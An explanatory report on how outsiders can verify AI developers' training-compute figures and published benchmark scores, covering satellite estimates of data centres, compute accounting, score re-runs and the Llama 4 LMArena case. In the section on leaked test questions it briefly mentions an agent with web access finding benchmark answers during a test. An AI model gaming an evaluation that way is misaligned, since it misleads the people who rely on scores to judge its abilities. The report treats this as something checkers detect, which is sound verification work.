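For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested this formula in *Training Compute Thresholds* on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

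Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters used per token. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, and the model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them per token. Its training compute is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both legal thresholds. Multiplying by all 1 trillion parameters would wrongly give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

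The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilization is usually between 20 and 60 percent when developers train language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, they would need 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is plausible, since Erben and colleagues note that large training runs usually last two to four months.

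The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers in the Llama calculation, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate. The two formulas give similar results when the developer discloses all the inputs, but can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of them.

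### What counts under the EU's rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either formula. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning after the main run. This includes the computing used to generate private training data with a model, even if the developer discards some of the text. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100.

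The European Commission leaves out several other uses of computing:

- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model
- research experiments that only teach the staff something
- the training of an older model whose answers the new one learns to imitate
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the new model's answers
- repeated calculations that a chip makes to save memory

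An outsider who could measure every operation at a site would therefore get a larger number than the total the law requires the developer to report, even if the developer had reported correctly.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgment. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, and still have met the accuracy standard. A checker looking for figures bunched just below the threshold should expect honest errors of this size.

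### Estimating a site's capacity from satellite images

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centers. Its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

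From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less are sharp enough to count the fans on each cooling unit. Cheaper, blurrier images can still show when construction crews cleared the land and put on the roof.

The next step is to convert the cooling equipment into power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling system has to be about as powerful as the equipment it cools. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. Then

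IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The total power of the site is the IT power multiplied by another factor, usually 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

To get from power to chips, the researchers divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

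number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. When the specifications aren't available, Epoch AI uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 1,000-watt chips would then hold about 57,000 chips.

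Images can't show which chips are inside. Unless the company has said, the researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. Finally, they convert the total to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

The last figure is the peak speed of one H100 with 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training.

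### How accurate the estimates are

The best check on a cooling estimate is a document that gives the true capacity. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

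This match supports the cooling estimate but not the later steps. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the page for this site, estimates each building's IT power at 79 MW, well under half the cooling capacity calculated from the image. Normal cooling overhead is far too small to explain the difference, but spare towers might explain it.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value where one was available, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference values. A separate analysis suggests that an IT power estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site listed at 100 MW means between 71 and 140 MW.

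Using several sources reduces the risk of a large error. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from its researchers' own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Agreement between a company's statement and an image is more convincing than agreement between two statements that may come from the same company.

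The largest published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI first took the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW). The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The researchers noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building that size, but they might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

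The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, and guessing which chips a building contains can add a larger error. Google Omaha's first and third buildings have the same estimated IT power, 79 MW. But Epoch AI estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000, because the third opened two years later and probably contains newer chips. If the assumed chip generation is wrong, the estimate of computing capacity could be off by almost a factor of three, even if the power figure is perfect.

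The opening date is also an estimate. Epoch AI lists the third building as operational from June 30, 2026, because an image from mid-May showed little work left. That building more than doubled the site's estimated computing capacity, so a delay of a few months would make a large difference to what the site could have trained in 2026.

The database is also incomplete. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Adding up a company's listed sites therefore gives only a minimum for its capacity.

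### What a site could have trained

The estimate for Google Omaha can be used to test a claim about training compute. The site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents. At an assumed 40 percent utilization, it performs

199,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second

At that rate it passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 18 hours and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 7 days. In 90 days it reaches about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

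| Assumptions | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 7 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit numbers, 60% utilization | 5 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit numbers, 20% utilization | 15 | 6.1 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit numbers at half the speed, 20% utilization, and true capacity lower by a factor of 1.4 | 41 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Under all these assumptions, a developer could have used the site to train a model above both thresholds within 90 days, but this doesn't show that it did. If the developer used 8 percent of the site for training over those 90 days and the rest for other work, it would stay just under 10^26 FLOP, and the building would look the same from above.

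Outside evidence gives an upper bound on training compute, so it can refute a claim that is too high. A site needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. If a startup with access to only 5,000 H100-equivalents told investors it had trained such a model in three months, a checker could reject the claim. The same evidence can't confirm that a large developer's model stayed below a threshold, because every large developer has the capacity to exceed it.

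### Permits, sales records and other outside signals

Permits are often the most detailed public source. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the power of each and the number of buildings planned. The generators can often run the whole site, but at some of the largest new sites they cover much less, so a checker who relied on them alone would underestimate the site's power. Companies also change their plans after they apply.

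Electricity data can help in the same way. Epoch AI has used announcements from MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, about large new customers. These show how much power a site may draw, while a utility's meter readings would show how much the site used. Thermal images from drones can help determine whether a finished building is operating.

Chip sales limit how much capacity a company can have. About 15 million H100-equivalents had reached customers worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates how many chips each large company owns. These figures include chips at small and hidden sites that satellite images miss, but they give little information about where the chips are. They are also not fully independent of the site estimates, because Epoch AI uses the ownership data to guess which chips a building contains.

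Securities filings provide another rough limit, because listed companies report their capital spending. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a company that has spent $19 billion on data centers probably has no more than about half a gigawatt of its own. The company writes the filing, so it isn't independent evidence, but auditors check the accounts. The spending figures also don't show how much computing power the company rents.

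Satellite images are especially useful for testing claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. At both sites, the images did not always match the announcements. The report also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images are a poor guide to the number of chips, their type and their power use. Epoch AI's results partly answer this objection for power use at large sites, but analysts still identify chip types mainly from other evidence.

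### What outsiders cannot see

Many developers rent their computing power, and the contracts are often secret. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Even when outsiders know that a company uses a site, they may not know whether it rents a tenth of the chips or all of them.

Images also cannot show how a developer divides its chips between training models and serving customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that standard accounting might not reveal a false claim that 20 percent of a data center was training models and 80 percent was serving users. At a site like Google Omaha, training for 90 days would use about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP on 20 percent of the site and 1.2 × 10^27 on all of it, so estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of five depending on the split.

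Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so the capacity of the largest site doesn't firmly limit the size of the run. Smaller sites are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. But the 16,000 H100-equivalents that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need only about 19 MW at Google Omaha's average efficiency. Some large sites are also hard to find, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

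### Checks that regulators could use now

A regulator can ask the developer for both calculations, one from the model and one from the hardware, and compare them. The EU's AI Office can do this, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, the comparison catches only large errors, and a dishonest developer could also submit two false figures that agree.

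Energy use provides a third estimate. If Google Omaha's equipment ran at its full 237 MW for the 7 days it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP, it would use about 42 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared a run of that size but used 84 gigawatt-hours for it would need to explain the difference. Low utilization is one innocent explanation, so the regulator would also need utilization records.

Cloud companies that rent out chips keep billing records. These show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them, as a large training run requires. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives an upper bound on the customer's training compute that doesn't depend on the customer's report. The records are less useful if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as with Google. European regulators also face the obstacle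 that about three quarters of the world's data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for these records as proof.

Regulators could also require companies to declare their large computing clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the reporting limit at a theoretical speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. The Google Omaha cluster has almost four times that speed. Regulators could use these declarations to see who is able to train a model above the threshold, but not who has done so.

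Staff may know about a training run that the developer left out of its report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs and interviews as among the few checks that need no new technology. It counts 287 named contributors in the technical report for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Hiding a large run from so many people would be difficult, but a developer might involve only a small, loyal group. Fewer people may also know about a run as AI systems do more of the work.

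### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that the work a developer declares is enough to explain how it used all its chips. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip per hour × utilization)

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, the run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours. The other 3.7 million would be enough for a second run of the same size, so the developer has to show what else the chips were doing.

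The result depends on the assumed utilization, which can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across kinds of work. Baker and colleagues recommend that the checker assume the chips were used efficiently. At 60 percent utilization, the declared run accounts for only 2.3 million chip-hours. Assuming efficient use makes undeclared work harder to overlook, but an honest developer with inefficient software will seem to have unexplained chip-hours.

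Another version estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. This avoids assuming that the developer worked efficiently, but the relationship between power and operations changes with the type of calculation, the amount of data the chip moves and the weather. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Repeated calculations also make compute figures ambiguous. During training, a chip needs the intermediate results of each prediction again when it calculates how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a training run declared as 10^25 FLOP that actually uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of this repetition.

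The EU doesn't count repeated calculations, so 10^25 FLOP may be the correct legal figure. But the extra 5 × 10^24 could also be undeclared training, and a checker can't tell which from the total alone. Repeating every prediction step once adds two operations to the usual six per parameter and token, an increase of one third. A checker who finds an increase of one half should therefore ask for the training code and an explanation of the rest.

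A third version compares power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Training models and serving customers can produce different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect them to be hard to tell apart if the developer wants to mislead the checker. They think temporary access to the code would help, because the checker could then measure how each declared job behaves.

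Even a small error in the accounts matters at the largest sites. If the accounts explain 90 percent of Google Omaha's chip-hours over 90 days, the remaining computing is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model above the American threshold. Compute accounting is more convincing as a check on a few thousand chips, or as evidence that a company used most of its computing as it reported.

Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to prove a data center hasn't hosted a large training run, and that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. A regulator with access to a developer's job logs could still start a rough version of compute accounting now. Versions that rely on sensors attached to the chips need more research.

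### Re-running part of the declared work

Job logs show what the developer says the chips did. A checker can test whether that is true by repeating some of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The checker picks two neighboring copies at random and reruns the training between them, starting from the earlier copy and using the same data and code. If the developer's records are accurate, the result should be very close to the later copy.

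A fairly small sample can be enough. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the checker re-runs *k* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of the intervals between saved copies of the model are false, 50 re-runs of randomly chosen intervals have a 92 percent chance of including at least one false interval. If the developer saved 10,000 copies during a run of 10^26 FLOP, the 50 re-runs would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a week on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization.

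This calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false interval. But re-running an honestly reported interval can give a slightly different result because of the hardware, so the checker has to allow small differences. A matching result also doesn't fully prove that the developer did the work as described, so Baker and colleagues recommend other tests, such as confirming that the training data came in a random order. Researchers have tested these methods only in limited experiments.

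The main practical obstacle is that the checker needs the model, its training data and its code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster that both sides trust. The checker would supply and run the machines, while the developer would control what information leaves the room. This would not require inventing new chips, but as of 2025 the clusters still had to be built.

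Re-running a declared training run can confirm that it took place and used about the stated number of operations. It can't show that the developer declared every run, so it works best together with compute accounting, which tests whether the chips had time for other work.

### Tracking and inspecting chips

Neither compute accounting nor re-running covers chips that the checker doesn't know about. A registry could record who owns each AI chip and where it is, from the factory until someone destroys it. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers, because only a few companies make the chips and developers can train one model across many sites.

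Inspectors would compare the registry with the chips in the building, but they wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the chips in a large registry were missing from their declared locations, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Security cameras could help show that nobody moves chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centers. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to trace.

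Inspections show how many chips a company has, which makes them better evidence than a satellite image, but they don't show what the chips have computed.

### Proposals for chips that report their own use

Future hardware could count its own operations and sign the result so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Some AI chips already have security features that might help, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough. Design flaws often can't be fixed after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

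One alternative is to add a separate device to each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed case that contains the AI chip and a second processor, which monitors the data and instructions going in and out. If someone opens the case, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign reports. The devices in a data center could combine their counts and certify that a model used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

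This would show whether a particular model stayed under a legal threshold, which satellite images cannot do. But it is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

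A model may build on the results of earlier jobs, so counting the operations of a single job isn't enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes that the devices also log the data that enters each job. A checker could then trace a model back through the jobs that contributed to it and add up their operations. The sum would be close to the cumulative total that the European threshold uses.

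## Checking published benchmark scores

A benchmark score is easier to check than a compute figure because outsiders can repeat the test on any released model. But the score also depends on how the tester ran the benchmark, so two honest testers can get different numbers for the same model.

### How a score is produced

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. The tester adds instructions to each question and sends both to the model. A program then finds the chosen letter in the model's answer and compares it with the correct one. The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

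Even a simple test like GPQA Diamond has no standard form. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running it and finds that each words its instructions differently. Their default temperature, the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, also differs. When Epoch AI tried several combinations on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The test has only 198 questions, so chance alone could explain that range.

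The way answers are graded can change a score considerably. In Epoch AI's tests, a few weak models scored about 15 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they didn't write their answers in the required format. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting answers worded as "The best answer is A". Its overall rating for Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

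Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use another AI model as the judge. *MLIRBench* (2026), a compiler benchmark, tested how much the choice of judge matters by grading the same 900 answers from nine models with two different judges. The second judge scored every model 1.2 to 6.7 points higher.

Testers have even more choices when they benchmark agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

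A benchmark score can also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher without limits than under the strictest ones. Some of its programs crashed under the strict limits, and generous limits also let it try methods that need more memory. Anthropic recommends doubting any lead of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

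A tester can also leave out tasks. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 334 of those 477 problems scores 70.0 percent, but it would score 66.8 percent on the full set if it failed all 23 omitted problems.

Finally, the tester decides how many attempts to allow. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, then

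chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 94 percent of the time. A score that counts the best of four attempts therefore measures something different from a score based on one.

Choosing among complete runs has a smaller effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, a developer who ran the benchmark five times and published only the best result would gain about 1.7 points on average.

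A developer can make all these choices without publishing a false number, and some of them are reasonable. For example, a good scaffold helps show the most a model can do. But a comparison becomes misleading when the developer tests its own model with a good scaffold and a rival's model with a basic one.

### How to re-run a score

The checker first needs the same model that produced the published score, but developers can change a model after release without changing its name. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models every day and found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got worse within days in July 2026, around the time OpenAI announced changes to it. The checker should therefore record the exact version and the date.

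A model with downloadable weights can't change in this way, but a company that hosts it may run it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or returned errors. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the scores were the same at all three levels. The developer's own service is useful for comparison, although a checker whose questions are secret may not want to send them there.

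The next step is to copy the developer's settings, including the instructions, temperature, scaffold, time limits and number of attempts. Even the interface used to connect to the model can matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both the company's setup and a standard one, and publish both scores. The difference between them shows how much the score depends on the setup.

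The checker then estimates the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. For one run on *n* questions with a share *p* correct, it is roughly

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80 percent correct, this gives 2.8 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 1.8 points for a benchmark with 500 questions. The final step is to divide the gap by the standard error:

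z = (reported score − re-run score) / standard error

If the two scores differ only by chance, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time, so a checker who tests many scores should expect some false positives.

Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65 percent for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is 3.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their instructions and temperature. A significant gap is a reason to ask the developer for its settings and logs before making any accusation.

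### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

Epoch AI has also compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models released up to 2025. It included the best model it had tested from each developer. The table gives the scores in percent and the gaps and standard errors in points.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
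| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

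None of the gaps between the reported scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. But the test can detect only large distortions. The standard error is about 2.7 points, so a reported score must differ from Epoch AI's by more than 5 points for the gap to be significant. If a developer added 3 points to an honest score, the test would detect it only about one time in five.

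Pooling the models makes the test more sensitive. Mistral did not report a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the other seven reported scores, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. The combined statistic is

combined z = sum of the gaps / √(sum of the squared standard errors)

The ratio is 8.0 / 7.2, or about 1.1, which is not significant. If each reported score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would fall above it about 6 percent of the time. The pooled data are therefore only slight evidence of inflation. An average inflation of 3 points would probably have shown up.

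The standard errors may also be too large for this comparison. A score can vary because the model answers the same question differently each time, or because the benchmark contains questions that suit the model. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. With 16 runs, variation in GPT-5's answers could produce a standard error of at most 0.64 points, so most of the 2.2-point standard error in the table must come from the choice of questions. But the developers used the same 198 questions, so questions that suit the model would raise both scores.

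The significance of the 1.1-point gap therefore depends on how many runs each developer averaged. If all seven had averaged 16 runs, the combined z would be at least 2.9, which is significant. If each had published a single run, the combined z could be as low as 1.0. Even a significant gap of this size could arise because developers know which settings suit their own models.

Epoch AI's selection of models also limits the conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a gap of 10 points, isn't in the table because Anthropic had a better model by then. Results on a multiple-choice test may also be weak evidence about agent benchmarks, where the tester has more decisions to make.

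Epoch AI is not completely independent of the companies it checks. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* notes. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI publishes the model's answers and how it graded them, so others can check its work.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its rating on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Maverick was in second place with 1417 points. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed the fine print in Meta's documentation. The model on LMArena was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", not the model that the public could download.

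In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the site adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder. The drop in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the site have nearly the same score.

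LMArena did not forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. But LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it changed its rules. A few weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that tuning a version for the top of the ranking had been "relatively easy" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that the released version had no such tuning.

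Some people also suspected that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to services that had not yet set up the model properly.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* reports that LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which was about the training data, not which model was used for each benchmark.

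LeCun's statement is important evidence because he was a senior insider, but it may not be a first-hand account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving after disagreements with the company. Meta's own documentation confirms that the company used a special version on LMArena, but the claim about other benchmarks depends more on LeCun's word.

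If LeCun is right, every published score could still be genuine. Meta would have changed which model "Llama 4 Maverick" referred to from one benchmark to the next, which is a form of redefinition. Re-running a single benchmark can easily miss this. For example, Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick was only 2.8 points below Meta's, well within the margin of error.

A better check is to run one public version on many benchmarks and compare the results with the published scores. Suppose a developer has four versions that are equally good on average, but whose scores on any one benchmark differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. Publishing the best version's score on each benchmark raises the results by about 2.1 points on average. With a standard error of 2.7 points per benchmark, a checker who re-ran ten benchmarks and averaged the gaps between the published and re-run scores would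 detect this about two times in three. The checker can also ask the developer for the exact model identifier behind every score, which takes almost no effort.

### Benchmarks that developers leave out

Developers can also make a model look better by reporting only the benchmarks that favor it. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good overall, but the difference between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the five most favorable, its model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points. Re-running those five benchmarks would confirm the scores, except for any part of the lead that came from lucky runs.

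To catch selective reporting, the checker needs a list of benchmarks that the developer didn't draw up for the new report. One source is the developer's report on its previous model. If a benchmark appeared there but is missing from the new report, the checker can run it. The omission may be innocent, for example if all leading models now score close to 100 percent on that benchmark.

Another source is a public index with a fixed list of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind its capabilities index, which covers 264 models. Some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside leaderboards. A fixed list prevents a developer from choosing only favorable benchmarks, but the developer can still train its models to do well on those on the list.

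*Coding claims vs hard evidence*, an analysis by the leaderboard website LLM Stats, compares developers' own coding results with independent evidence for 49 models. The correlation is 0.79, so models with high reported scores usually do well in independent tests too. But this can't rule out general inflation, because the correlation would be the same if every developer added 5 points to its scores.

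### Leaked test questions

A model may score well because it saw the test questions during training. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, which often includes published benchmarks. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. Re-running the same questions would reproduce the inflated score.

Fresh questions are a better test. The checker writes new questions of the same kind after the model's training has ended and compares the scores on the old and new sets. The new questions may simply be harder, so the checker also needs reference models that could not have seen the old ones, such as models trained before the benchmark came out. Then

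effect of the leak = (old score − new score) for the suspect model − (old score − new score) for the reference models

For example, suppose the suspect model scores 85 percent on the old questions and 72 percent on the new ones, while a reference model scores 70 and 66 percent. The suspect model drops 13 points and the reference model drops 4, so the estimated effect is 9 points. With 200 questions in each set and independent errors, the standard error is about 6 points, so even an effect this large would not be statistically significant. It would be significant with 1,000 questions in each set.

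SWE-bench Verified shows why the reference models matter. Its problems come from public software projects, so models may have been trained on both the problems and their solutions. Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026* reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because of flawed tests and leaked questions, and that models score more than 30 points lower on the newer SWE-bench Pro. But SWE-bench Pro also uses harder projects, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from leaked questions.

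Another approach is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing program that uses questions developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can contribute questions, and NIST runs leading models on them. The questions are harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send them there. The first test is then the most trustworthy, unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions and the tester can confirm that it hasn't kept them.

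### How many scores anyone has checked

Independent checks of published scores are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party. Many of the results came from independent leaderboards rather than developers. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1 percent, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 percent.

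When different organizations report results for the same model and benchmark, their scores often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had used the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold. That threshold doesn't account for random error, and on a benchmark as small as GPQA Diamond two honestly reported scores can differ by 5 points, so a difference above the threshold doesn't necessarily mean that either score is wrong.

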